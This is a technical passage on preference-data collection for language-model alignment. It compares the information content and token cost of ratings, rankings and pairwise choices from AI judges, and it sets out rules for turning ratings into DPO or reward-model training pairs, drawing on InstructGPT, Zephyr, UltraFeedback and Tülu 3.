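A forced choice between two responses has two possible results, so it can carry at most one bit. A ranking of K responses has K! possible results (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), which gives a maximum of log₂(K!) bits. Rating K responses on a scale with L levels has L^K possible results, which gives a maximum of K log₂ L bits.

| Label | Maximum bits | K = 4 | K = 7 |
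|---|---|---|---|
| One forced choice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full ranking | log₂(K!) | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| K ratings from 1 to 5 | K log₂ 5 | 9.3 | 16.3 |
| K ratings from 0 to 100 | K log₂ 101 | 26.6 | 46.6 |

By this count ratings win easily, but the count measures only how much a label could convey. A judge that picks winners at random produces a full bit with every choice, and none of it is about quality. If a judge is right with probability $p$, and either response is equally likely to be the better one, each choice conveys

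$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which response is better. That comes to 0.28 bits for a judge that is right 80% of the time and 0.53 bits for one that is right 90% of the time.

Ratings also carry much less information than their scale allows. Gondara and colleagues tested judges on a scale of 0 to 100 and found only 7 to 10 effective levels, which lowers the maximum from 6.7 bits per rating to about 3. Part of that is noise, and part reflects how harsh the judge is, which has no effect on preference pairs.

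### How many comparisons a ranking is worth

Fisher information is a more useful measure because it accounts for noise. It describes how precisely a set of labels determines the hidden scores. With plenty of data, doubling it halves the variance of the best estimate. The information from independent labels adds up, so we can calculate how many separate comparisons would give as much information as one ranking.

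The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of picks, so the information in a ranking is the sum of the information in its picks.

Suppose $m$ responses remain and response $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being the next pick. The logarithm of the probability of the actual pick is the winner's score minus $\log \sum_j e^{r_j}$. If response $i$ wins, the derivative of this with respect to $r_i$ is $1 - p_i$, and otherwise it is $-p_i$. The average square of the derivative is the information about $r_i$:

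$$p_i(1-p_i)^2 + (1-p_i)\,p_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i)$$

Adding this up over the remaining responses gives the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. If all the responses are equally good, each $p_i$ is $1/m$ and the trace is $1 - 1/m$. A full ranking has one pick from K responses, one from K − 1, and so on down to 2, so its trace is

$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big) = K - H_K, \qquad H_K = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K$$

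$H_K$ is the K-th harmonic number. One comparison is a ranking with K = 2, so its trace is 2 − 1.5 = 1/2. A ranking of K responses is therefore worth $2(K - H_K)$ comparisons, if those comparisons cover all the pairs evenly.

| K | Pairs the ranking implies | Trace | Worth in comparisons | Worth of picking only the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.92 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
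| 7 | 21 | 4.41 | 8.8 | 1.7 |

A ranking of four responses contains six pairs but carries only as much information as 3.8 separate comparisons, because the pairs overlap. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so that pair adds no information. The overlap grows as the list gets longer. An eighth response creates seven more pairs but adds only as much information as 1.75 comparisons.

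Picking only the best response gives less information than two pairwise comparisons, however many responses the judge sees. Picking the best of seven settles six pairs, so counting settled pairs greatly overstates how much information this label carries. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a learner that chooses which items to show. Showing more items at once doesn't improve the best achievable performance, but getting back a longer ranking does. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found much the same in experiments on simulated driving and lunar landing. After 25 queries, the system had learned as much from full rankings of three options as from picks of the best of five.

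These values change when the responses differ in quality. In the earlier bread example, the four answers had hidden scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Comparing the best answer with the worst has a trace of 0.09, because the result is nearly certain in advance. The full ranking has a trace of 1.29, against 1.69 for six separate comparisons, so it keeps about 76% of their information, compared with 64% when the answers are equally good.

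The calculation also assumes that the judge is no noisier with a long list than with a short one, which is doubtful. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that noise increases with the number of items shown, and cite advice to show people no more than seven. Information falls with the square of the noise. On the figures above, a ranking of seven has 2.3 times the information of a ranking of four, so it loses its advantage if the longer list makes the judge about 1.5 times as noisy. GPT-4's rankings of seven responses often changed when Devine shuffled the list, which suggests that this is a real concern.

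### Fitting a ranking whole or as pairs

A developer can fit the Plackett–Luce model directly to rankings, or split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model as if the pairs were independent. OpenAI split the rankings for InstructGPT. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that both methods converge on the true reward as the number of rankings grows, but that fitting whole rankings has lower asymptotic variance, so it is more precise when there is a lot of data.

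The proof assumes that the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a linear function of fixed, known features of the prompt and response. The second assumption would hold if a developer trained only the last layer of a reward model and the true reward were linear in that layer's inputs. Under these assumptions, fitting whole rankings is maximum likelihood estimation with the correct model, and no comparable method is more accurate given enough data. Splitting rankings into pairs uses a slightly wrong likelihood because it treats overlapping pairs as independent.

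Zhu and colleagues checked the result in a simulation. They drew the features and the true parameters from a three-dimensional normal distribution and generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine items. Both methods had less error with more rankings. The method that used whole rankings had the smaller error, by a wider margin with nine items than with four.

How much does splitting lose? For equally good responses, their variance formula gives a simple answer. A ranking that a developer splits into pairs is worth

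$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

comparisons. This is 3.6 for K = 4, against 3.8 for the whole ranking, and 7.9 for K = 7, against 8.8. Splitting therefore wastes 6% of the information in a ranking of four and 11% in a ranking of seven. That is a small price for being able to use standard training code. It's a bigger mistake to count the 21 pairs as 21 independent pieces of evidence when estimating how uncertain the result is. The true variance is then about 2.7 times the apparent one.

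The result about variance says nothing on whether longer rankings help. In fact, the error bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for whole rankings gets worse as K increases, which they put down to a loose analysis. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved the first guarantee that improves with the length of the ranking. If the learner chooses K responses in each of T rounds and a labeler ranks them, the shortfall in reward is at most on the order of

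$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. Doubling K helps as much as doubling the number of rankings. This fits the Fisher calculation, in which the value of a ranking grows roughly in proportion to K. The guarantee depends on an algorithm that picks the responses it is most uncertain about, and it also assumes a linear reward and the Plackett–Luce model.

In their experiments, however, splitting the rankings into pairs worked better than fitting them whole. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because their algorithm adjusts its estimate in small steps after each ranking and never computes the full maximum likelihood estimate. Splitting a ranking of seven into pairs gives the algorithm 21 steps, while fitting it whole gives at most seven, which may explain the difference. Reward models also learn in small steps, so the theoretical advantage of whole rankings may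 not show up in practice.

A very consistent judge creates another difficulty. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time and C also beats B 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that A and C are evenly matched. If A's win rate against B is 99.9% instead, the predicted chance that A beats C rises from 50% to 91%, yet a few labels can't distinguish 99% from 99.9%. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) summarizes a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that the Plackett–Luce model is less sensitive to such small changes than Bradley–Terry, although both become fragile. The AI judges of 2026 usually return the same verdict when asked twice, so the problem probably affects them more than it affects human labelers.

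### When comparing beats scoring

Two ratings don't necessarily carry as much information as a pairwise choice, even though they show which response scored higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) explain why in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, an earlier version of the 2015 study. If people chose between two items by privately scoring each one and reporting which score was higher, ratings would be at least as informative as choices, because processing data can't add information to it (the data processing inequality). If they compare the items in some other way, a choice is a new measurement with its own noise, so this argument doesn't apply.

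The researchers tested whether this happens by running seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They randomly assigned 100 workers per task either to give numbers or to choose between two items. They then converted the numbers into choices and counted each tie as half an error. The figures below come from the 2015 version. The last two tasks had no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers.

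| Task | Error when choosing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Counts of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |

Workers made fewer errors when choosing in six of the seven tasks, though the differences were small in several. The exception was the taglines, which are probably the closest of the seven to judging chat responses. Workers also took only 44–73% as long to finish the version with choices as the other version.

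A choice can be more accurate than a score and still say less, because it leaves out the size of the difference. Shah and colleagues therefore compared the best achievable error in estimating the quality of $d$ items from $n$ labels. They assumed normally distributed noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for scores and $\sigma$ for choices. The squared error per item is

$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n} \;\;\text{for scores}, \qquad b\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} \;\;\text{for choices}$$

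where $b$ depends on the noise and the range of qualities, but hardly at all on $n$ or $d$. A larger budget or a longer list of items therefore doesn't favor either format. The better one is simply the one with low enough noise.

Their bounds on $b$ are too far apart to show how low that is, but it can be calculated directly for two responses of nearly equal quality. If a judge scored both responses privately and reported only which was higher, its choice would keep $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the information the scores carry about the difference. To match the ratings, a direct choice can therefore have at most about 80% as much noise as the difference between two ratings (the square root of $2/\pi$ is about 0.8). This assumes ratings fine enough to avoid ties. GPT-5's scores in Landesberg's test tied on 60% of pairs, so the requirement is much easier to meet for a judge like that.

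The researchers also combined the labels of five workers at a time for three of the tasks. Estimates from choices had about half the squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and somewhat less for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). The two formats had nearly equal error for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). The order of the items was more accurate with choices in all three tasks.

The 2014 version recommends collecting a few labels in each format on items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing a format. This is also sensible for someone setting up an AI judge, and it costs very little. The specific results for people may not apply to AI judges.

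### Counting tokens

People find comparing quicker than scoring, but a language model is usually quicker at scoring, because it has to read two responses to compare them. Scoring is usually cheaper too, since services that run the model charge for every token it reads and writes.

Suppose the judge's instructions take $s$ tokens, the prompt takes $q$ and each response takes $t$. The table uses $s$ = 300, $q$ = 200 and $t$ = 500.

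| Scheme | Calls | Tokens read | K = 4 | K = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each response alone | K | K(s + q + t) | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Compare all pairs in both orders | K(K − 1) | K(K − 1)(s + q + 2t) | 18,000 | 63,000 |
| Rank all responses once | 1 | s + q + Kt | 2,500 | 4,000 |

A single ranking takes even less compute than separate ratings, because the judge reads the instructions and the prompt only once. Comparing all pairs takes far more, since the judge reads each response 2(K − 1) times, or 12 times for K = 7.

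The judge's output adds to this cost, and output tokens generally cost several times as much as input tokens. Suppose they cost five times as much, and the judge writes a 100-token explanation for each rating, each comparison and each response in a ranking. Labeling seven responses then costs the equivalent of 10,500 input tokens in total with ratings, 84,000 with all pairs and 7,500 with a ranking. If the judge reasons for 2,000 tokens per call, the output alone costs the equivalent of 10,000 input tokens per call. The number of calls then affects the total much more than the length of the responses does, though a judge would presumably reason for longer about seven responses than about one.

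Rankings look even better when measured by information per token. A ranking of seven responses takes 4,000 tokens and gives as much information as 8.8 comparisons, so it uses about 450 tokens per comparison, while a direct comparison in one order uses 1,500. The judge could be about 1.8 times as noisy when ranking as when comparing directly and still give as much information per token.

For seven responses, comparing every pair takes nine times as many tokens as rating each response once. If ratings are fine enough to avoid ties, the extra tokens are worthwhile only when the noise in a comparison is below about 70% of the noise in the difference between two ratings. Comparing may well be worthwhile for developers whose ratings are coarse and whose judge is good at comparing.

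These estimates assume that errors in different calls are independent. Five rankings of seven responses, each with the responses in a new order, take 20,000 tokens. In theory they are worth 44 comparisons, slightly more than the 42 calls needed to compare all pairs in both orders, and they use less than a third of the tokens. But repetition removes only the errors that vary from call to call. A judge that overrates long responses will do so in all five rankings. Repeating an identical prompt helps even less with a current judge, because the answer rarely changes.

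A developer could also skip labels and train a model to imitate responses written by a stronger one. Sharma, Keh and colleagues note in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that it may cost more to have a strong model compare responses than to have it write a good one, because comparing requires so much reading. In the example above, writing a 500-token response costs as much as 2,700 input tokens, while comparing one pair in both orders costs as much as 3,000, not counting any explanation.

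### Sorting and comparing only some pairs

A developer can rank K responses without comparing every pair. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so sorting K responses takes at least log₂(K!) comparisons in the worst case. This rounds up to 5 comparisons for four responses and 13 for seven.

Binary insertion comes close to this minimum. It builds up a sorted list one response at a time:

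1. The judge compares the new response with the one in the middle of the list.
2. If the new response wins, the search continues in the upper half of the list, and otherwise in the lower half.
3. The judge repeats this with the middle of the remaining part until only one place is left.

Sorting takes at most 5 comparisons for four responses, 14 for seven and 49 for sixteen, which have 120 pairs. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, sorting seven responses takes up to 42,000 tokens, compared with 63,000 for judging every pair. Sorting avoids few comparisons on short lists, and it always uses far more tokens than a single ranking.

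*Listwise Reward Estimation* uses this method to learn from judgments of an agent's behavior. Placing each new example took about two comparisons. The researchers measure feedback efficiency, which is the number of preference pairs divided by the number of judgments. Sorting seven responses with 14 comparisons would give 21 pairs, for an efficiency of 21/14 = 1.5. As with rankings, the inferred pairs add no independent evidence.

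Sorting is also sensitive to mistakes. If each verdict is right 90% of the time and a response needs three of them, all three will be right only 73% of the time. A wrong verdict at the start sends the response to the wrong half of the list, and no later comparison can correct that. When the judge compares every pair, a wrong verdict is only one of six for that response. Sorting would also hide any cycle in the judge's preferences, because the judge never compares the pairs whose order is inferred.

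Another way to reduce the number of pairs the judge must compare is to choose a fixed subset and estimate scores from the results. The pairs must link all the responses, directly or through others, to place them on one scale. Shah and colleagues showed that the pattern of links affects accuracy. For a fixed number of comparisons, comparing every response with one central response is as accurate as comparing all pairs, up to a constant factor, and the same is true of a sparse but well-connected network in which each response is compared with only a few others. A chain, in which A is compared with B, B with C and so on, gets steadily less accurate as the list grows, because errors accumulate along it. In their experiments on Mechanical Turk, comparing all pairs generally gave the lowest error and the chain the highest.

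With only a few responses, the constant factors matter too. The table applies their framework to seven equally good responses. For each pattern, it shows the variance of the estimated scores relative to covering all pairs with the same total number of comparisons.

| Pattern | Different pairs | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 21 | 1.0 |
| Ring (a chain with its ends joined) | 7 | 1.6 |
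| One central response against the rest | 6 | 1.7 |
| Chain | 6 | 2.7 |

If a developer can run 21 comparisons, covering all 21 pairs once is better than repeating a smaller set. Sparse patterns are for developers who can run only six or seven comparisons.

Win rates show the size of a quality gap only if the judge's verdicts vary. If the judge always gives the same verdict on a given pair, comparing every response with one central response would split the others into two groups without showing the order within each. A sorting algorithm would suit such a judge much better.

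When there are too many responses for a judge to rank at once, a developer can have it rank small, overlapping groups. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for finding the most informative groups.

Combining formats may also be worthwhile. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose quality their model learns, so they can estimate one set of scores from both ratings and comparisons. In simulations with a fixed budget, using both was more accurate than using either alone when the top items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on them. For seven responses, a developer might rate all of them and then compare the best three with each other in both orders. That would take 7,000 + 9,000 = 16,000 tokens, about a quarter of the tokens needed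 to compare every pair in both orders.

### A check against real spending

Bansal and colleagues, whose comparison of GPT-3.5's ratings and choices appears in the previous section, reported in 2023 that they spent $150 on 24,600 ratings and $600 on 46,500 pairs, with each pair judged in both orders.

| | Ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $150 | $600 |
| Calls | 24,600 | 93,000 |
| Cost per call | 0.61 cents | 0.65 cents |
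| Cost per rating or per pair | 0.61 cents | 1.29 cents |

A call to compare two responses cost only 6% more than a call to rate one. Responses were limited to 128 tokens, so a second one added little to the input. With 500 tokens of instructions and prompt, as in the example above, the formula predicts a difference of 20%. Longer instructions would lower that figure, and the reported totals are presumably rounded.

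The difference in cost came mainly from the number of calls. Each instruction had five responses. Rating all five cost about 3 cents, and comparing all ten pairs would have cost about 13 cents, or 4.2 times as much, while the formula gives 4.8 times.

Ties raise the price of a usable label. The 24,600 ratings imply about 49,000 pairs, but 57% of these tied, leaving roughly 21,000 with a winner at 0.7 cents each. The pairwise choices tied on 47% of pairs, leaving about 24,600 with a winner at 2.4 cents each. A pair with a winner cost more than three times as much from choices as from ratings. Prices per token have changed since then, but this ratio depends mainly on the number of calls and the share of ties. The gap would be smaller for a current judge that seldom reverses its choices but still gives many equal ratings.

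## Turning ratings and rankings into training pairs

Once a judge has rated several responses to a prompt, the developer has to decide which ones to pair, and this choice greatly affects the size of the dataset. Cui and colleagues made 340,025 pairs from UltraFeedback's ratings to train a reward model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a version of the dataset for DPO with one pair per prompt, or about 61,100 training pairs.

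### Five rules applied to one prompt

In the bread example, the judge rated answers A and B 4, answer C 2 and answer D 1. A developer could apply any of these rules:

- **All-pairs** uses every pair in which one response has a higher rating than the other.
- **Random-rejected** pairs the top response with one drawn at random from the rest.
- **Best-versus-worst** pairs the top response with the bottom one.
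- **Adjacent ranks** pairs each response with those at the next rating down.
- **A minimum score gap** keeps only pairs whose ratings differ by some set amount, here 2 points. It can also serve as a filter on any of the other rules.

| Rule | Pairs | Average rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| All-pairs | A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D | 2.2 |
| Random-rejected | A over C or A over D | 2.5 |
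| Best-versus-worst | A over D | 3.0 |
| Adjacent ranks | A over C, B over C, C over D | 1.7 |
| Minimum gap of 2 | A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D | 2.5 |

Where a rule needs a single top response, the table uses A, as if a coin flip had picked it over B. In the table, random-rejected skips B because it has the same rating as A, but not every version of the rule skips ties.

All-pairs discards only the tie between A and B. It also marks C as chosen over D, although C is a wrong answer. That pair makes sense for a reward model, which has to score bad responses as well as good ones. It's less clearly useful for DPO, where it pushes the language model toward one wrong answer and away from another. Random-rejected and best-versus-worst avoid this pair because they always use a top-rated response as the chosen one, though that response can still be bad if all of them are.

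Best-versus-worst pairing leaves B and C out of the training data, although the developer needed their ratings to know that A was rated highest and D lowest. With one pair per prompt, more than half of UltraFeedback's 255,864 responses never appear in training.

The minimum gap removes the pair C over D because a one-point difference may be noise. Cui and colleagues applied a similar filter to Stanford SHP, a dataset of preferences from online communities, which they mixed with UltraFeedback. They kept a pair only if one response's score was more than twice the other's.

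All five rules discard the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that standard DPO therefore treats every pair as equally informative, whether the rejected response has a factual error or is just clumsier in style.

### The expected quality gap

We can calculate the average difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses for each rule. Suppose the quality of K responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution and is measured in standard deviations from the mean. Let $e_K$ be the expected quality of the best response. For four responses, the expected qualities from best to worst are 1.03, 0.30, −0.30 and −1.03, so $e_4$ = 1.03.

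Best-versus-worst has an expected gap of $2e_K$, because the worst response is as far below the mean as the best is above it. For random-rejected, the other K − 1 responses must average $-e_K/(K-1)$, since all K average zero. The expected gap is therefore

$$e_K + \frac{e_K}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,e_K$$

A pair drawn at random and put in the right order has an expected gap of $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, about 1.13, for any K. Using all pairs gives the same average gap because it includes each pair once. Pairing adjacent ranks divides the distance from best to worst into K − 1 steps.

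| Rule | K = 4 | K = 7 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst | 2.06 | 2.70 | 3.53 |
| Random-rejected | 1.37 | 1.58 | 1.88 |
| Random pair, or all-pairs | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Adjacent ranks | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

Collecting more responses widens the gap considerably for best-versus-worst but much less for random-rejected.

These figures assume that the judge's scores match true quality exactly. Suppose instead that each score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and quality. A response that scores $s$ standard deviations above the mean score is then, on average, only $\rho s$ standard deviations above the mean quality. All the rules select by score, so noise multiplies every expected gap by the same factor, $\rho$.

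For a sense of scale, the human labelers for InstructGPT agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. If they were equally noisy and made independent errors, this corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.8. For four responses, the result would be:

| Rule | Expected gap | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst | 1.65 | 6% |
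| Random-rejected | 1.10 | 16% |
| Random pair, or all-pairs | 0.90 | 20% |
| Adjacent ranks | 0.55 | 29% |

Noise shrinks all the gaps in proportion, but it doesn't produce wrong labels at the same rate for every pair. The same judge mislabels pairs of adjacent ranks nearly five times as often as best-versus-worst pairs.

The spread in quality also affects the expected gap, both directly and through $\rho$. Responses from one model may differ half as much as responses from several. With the same amount of noise in each score, $\rho$ then falls from 0.8 to about 0.55, and the expected gap for best-versus-worst pairs falls by about two-thirds, from 1.65 to 0.57 on the original scale.

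### InstructGPT and all-pairs

OpenAI used all-pairs to train the reward model for InstructGPT. Human labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs, minus any ties. The procedure works equally well with rankings from an AI judge.

The researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling spreads those pairs across the dataset, so the model may update on the same response eight separate times, much like training for eight passes. OpenAI found that the reward model also overfit quickly when trained for more than one pass.

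The solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together as a single batch element, so that they contribute to the same update. The loss for one prompt is the average over its pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_x(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_c,\,y_r)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on new comparisons. It also saves compute, because the reward model scores each response once and reuses the score in every pair. Nine responses need nine scores, while processing the 36 pairs separately would mean scoring each response eight times. One batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs.

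Lambert points out that the average also stops prompts with more responses from dominating training just because they produce more pairs. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

A simpler precaution is to limit the number of pairs per prompt. Cui and colleagues did this with two of the human datasets in their mixture, drawing at most five random pairs for each post. This reduces repetition but discards comparisons that OpenAI's method would have kept.

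### Zephyr and random-rejected

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face made random-rejected pairing popular in *Zephyr* (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they marked the highest-scoring response as chosen and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected.

"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" pairs the highest-scoring of UltraFeedback's four responses with a rejected response drawn at random from the other three. The paper chose a random response over the lowest-scoring one to encourage diversity and make the DPO objective more challenging. The first reason makes sense because the models in UltraFeedback's pool varied so much in ability. The worst of four responses would usually come from one of the weakest models, so the rejected responses would mostly show the faults of those few models. A random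 draw also includes decent responses from better models.

The second reason follows from the loss, which gives little weight to pairs the model already separates easily. For four responses, random-rejected lowers the expected gap by a third compared with best-versus-worst. It is equally likely to draw the worst, third-best or second-best response, whose expected gaps from the best are 2.06, 1.33 and 0.73.

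But harder pairs are also more often mislabeled. With the noise assumed above, the judge puts its top two responses in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time. A pair can be hard because the difference is subtle or because the label is wrong, and DPO can't distinguish the two cases.

Ties make this worse, and the paper gives two different descriptions of how it handles them. It first says the rejected response comes from those with a lower score, but when describing the dataset, it says the response comes from the remaining three. Under the second version, B in the bread example would have a one-in-three chance of being rejected in favor of A, even though the judge rated them equally. This could affect many pairs. When Gondara and colleagues had judges rate UltraFeedback responses from 1 to 5, at least 60% of prompts had a tie for the top score. If a third of those prompts produced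 a pair of tied responses, a fifth of the dataset would have arbitrary labels. The share would be smaller on a finer scale.

### Which score picks the winner

UltraFeedback has two kinds of score, the mean of the four aspect ratings and the overall score that came with GPT-4's critique. A developer must choose between them before applying any of the rules.

In late 2023, Argilla, a data-labeling software company, found a fault in the overall scores. Its staff sorted the chosen responses in Zephyr's training data by score and read some of the highest-scoring ones. Several were poor. GPT-4 had written highly negative critiques of them but given them very high scores, in most cases the maximum of 10, according to Argilla's *notus-7b-v1*. The staff soon found hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. They reported it to UltraFeedback's developers and the Zephyr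 team.

Overrating a bad response is especially harmful when a rule chooses the response with the highest score. If the judge wrongly gives a bad response a 10, that response will nearly always be chosen or tie for the top score, and the rejected response will probably be better. An equally large error on a middling response might never reach the training data.

Argilla then made a new set of pairs using the mean of the aspect ratings, and the chosen response changed for about half of the prompts. The 2,000 bad scores can't explain most of this, because they can affect at most about 3% of UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts. The highest overall score and the highest mean rating must often have gone to different responses, even where both were sound. If the two measures had been unrelated, the chosen response would have changed for 75% of prompts, so 50% is a large change. Ties probably account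 for part of it, since the overall scores are whole numbers and responses would often share the top score.

The disagreement may matter less than it seems. Argilla trained a chat model on the new pairs, with Zephyr's recipe otherwise unchanged, and the model performed about as well as Zephyr on benchmarks. The scores may have disagreed mostly on pairs of about equally good responses, where changing the winner would make little difference. Argilla did not settle which kind of score would work better once the faulty ones had been fixed.

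The change also affects anyone trying to reproduce Zephyr. The paper describes its chosen response as the one with the highest mean score, which suggests an average of the aspect ratings, but according to Argilla the data used the overall scores. Someone who followed the paper would therefore choose a different response for about half the prompts.

UltraFeedback also included prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and new scores couldn't fix that problem. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed it out, and Argilla acknowledged that the TruthfulQA results of both Zephyr and its own model were probably inaccurate. Argilla planned to remove these prompts from later releases. A paper that reports training on "UltraFeedback" may therefore have used the old or new scores, with or without the TruthfulQA prompts.

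### What averaging hides

Averaging the ratings for four aspects lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Suppose one response has 5 for instruction-following, helpfulness and honesty but 2 for truthfulness, and another has 4 for everything. The first is preferred, with a mean of 4.25 against 4, although the judge rated it much less truthful. A developer who cares most about truthfulness could give it more weight or reject any response that scores below 3 on it, but only before making the pairs, because the finished pairs don't contain the separate ratings.

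*Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 of UltraFeedback's pairs with other models to test which values the pairs reflect. Two general reward models scored the chosen response higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained only on safety did so in 45.2%. The study interprets this as a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. A simpler reading is that the labels have little to do with safety, which wasn't one of the four aspects rated. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points, so 45.2% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

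### Keeping or dropping ties

Most recipes drop tied pairs. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's labelers to give similar responses the same rank but left the tied pairs out of the reward model's training.

Ties can also be kept. For *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answers questions by browsing the web, OpenAI trained the reward model on ties as if each response had a 50% chance of winning. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores from the reward model, the loss for a tie is

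$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-d)$$

If a tie is kept as a training pair with a target of 0.5, the cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the reward model gives both responses the same score, and it rises to 1.13 when the scores are 2 points apart. Training on the tie therefore teaches the model that the two responses are about equally good, which it can't learn from the pair if the developer drops it.

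This works only if the responses are equally good, and responses with tied ratings often aren't. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare responses that it had scored equally, its choices usually matched the reference labels. Treating those ties as 50% labels would have taught the reward model to ignore real differences. A developer can get better evidence of a tie by asking the judge directly whether the two responses are equally good. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) did this with Llama and Qwen models, which saw both responses and answered yes or no. The developer could also break the tie by having the judge choose between the responses, which takes one or two more calls.

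A tie for the top score is a smaller problem when using one pair per prompt than when using every pair, as long as some response scored lower. The developer can pick one of the tied responses at random as the preferred response and a lower-scored one as the rejected response, and the label will still agree with the ratings. If all the responses tie, the prompt yields no pair.

### Tülu 3 and later recipes

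*Tulu 3* (2024) combined Zephyr's rule for choosing pairs with Argilla's choice of score. For each prompt, it drew four models at random and had GPT-4o rate their responses from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects as UltraFeedback. It took the response with the highest mean as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with a lower mean. As described, this rules out pairs of tied responses. The resulting dataset has about 270,000 pairs, with responses from 24 models, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026).

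Researchers have also continued to use Zephyr's original pairs, often as a fixed dataset for testing something else. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained on them in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* to study how far DPO should let a model move from its reference model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* used them as recently as 2026. Conclusions about DPO from such studies may partly depend on the rejected responses having been picked at random, even when the study isn't about how to make pairs.

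Olmo 3, from the same institute as Tülu 3, moved away from this approach. For some pairs, its developers took one response from a large model and one from a small model, without using a judge. In other pairs, they deliberately made the rejected response worse. Both methods set the quality gap through the choice of responses, so the gap depends less on which of four ratings happens to be highest.

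### Checking the finished pairs

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to check five open DPO datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's data, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth dataset, which contains only code, perhaps because errors in code are easier to recognize.

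Djuhera and colleagues call the other 20–30% misaligned, but the reward model makes mistakes too. Suppose the judge and the reward model each have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality and make independent errors. With random-rejected pairs from four responses, they would agree on about 76% of pairs, although only 16% of the labels would be wrong. The observed agreement is therefore about what two fairly good scorers would produce. Removing every pair on which they disagreed would discard many correct labels along with the wrong ones, and most of the discarded pairs would contain responses of similar quality.

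## Evidence on which pairs to train on

Few researchers have trained models on pairs chosen by different rules while keeping everything else the same. Melikidze and colleagues did this with nine rules, including random-rejected and best-versus-worst.

### The ActiveUltraFeedback experiment

The experiment had four steps:

1. Thirty open models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, answered about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.
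2. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters rated each response alone, from 1 to 5, on UltraFeedback's four aspects. The researchers took the mean of the judge's probabilities for each aspect and averaged the four results.
3. Each rule picked one pair of responses per prompt.
4. For each rule, the researchers trained a chat model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. Both started from Tülu 3 8B as it was before its own preference training.

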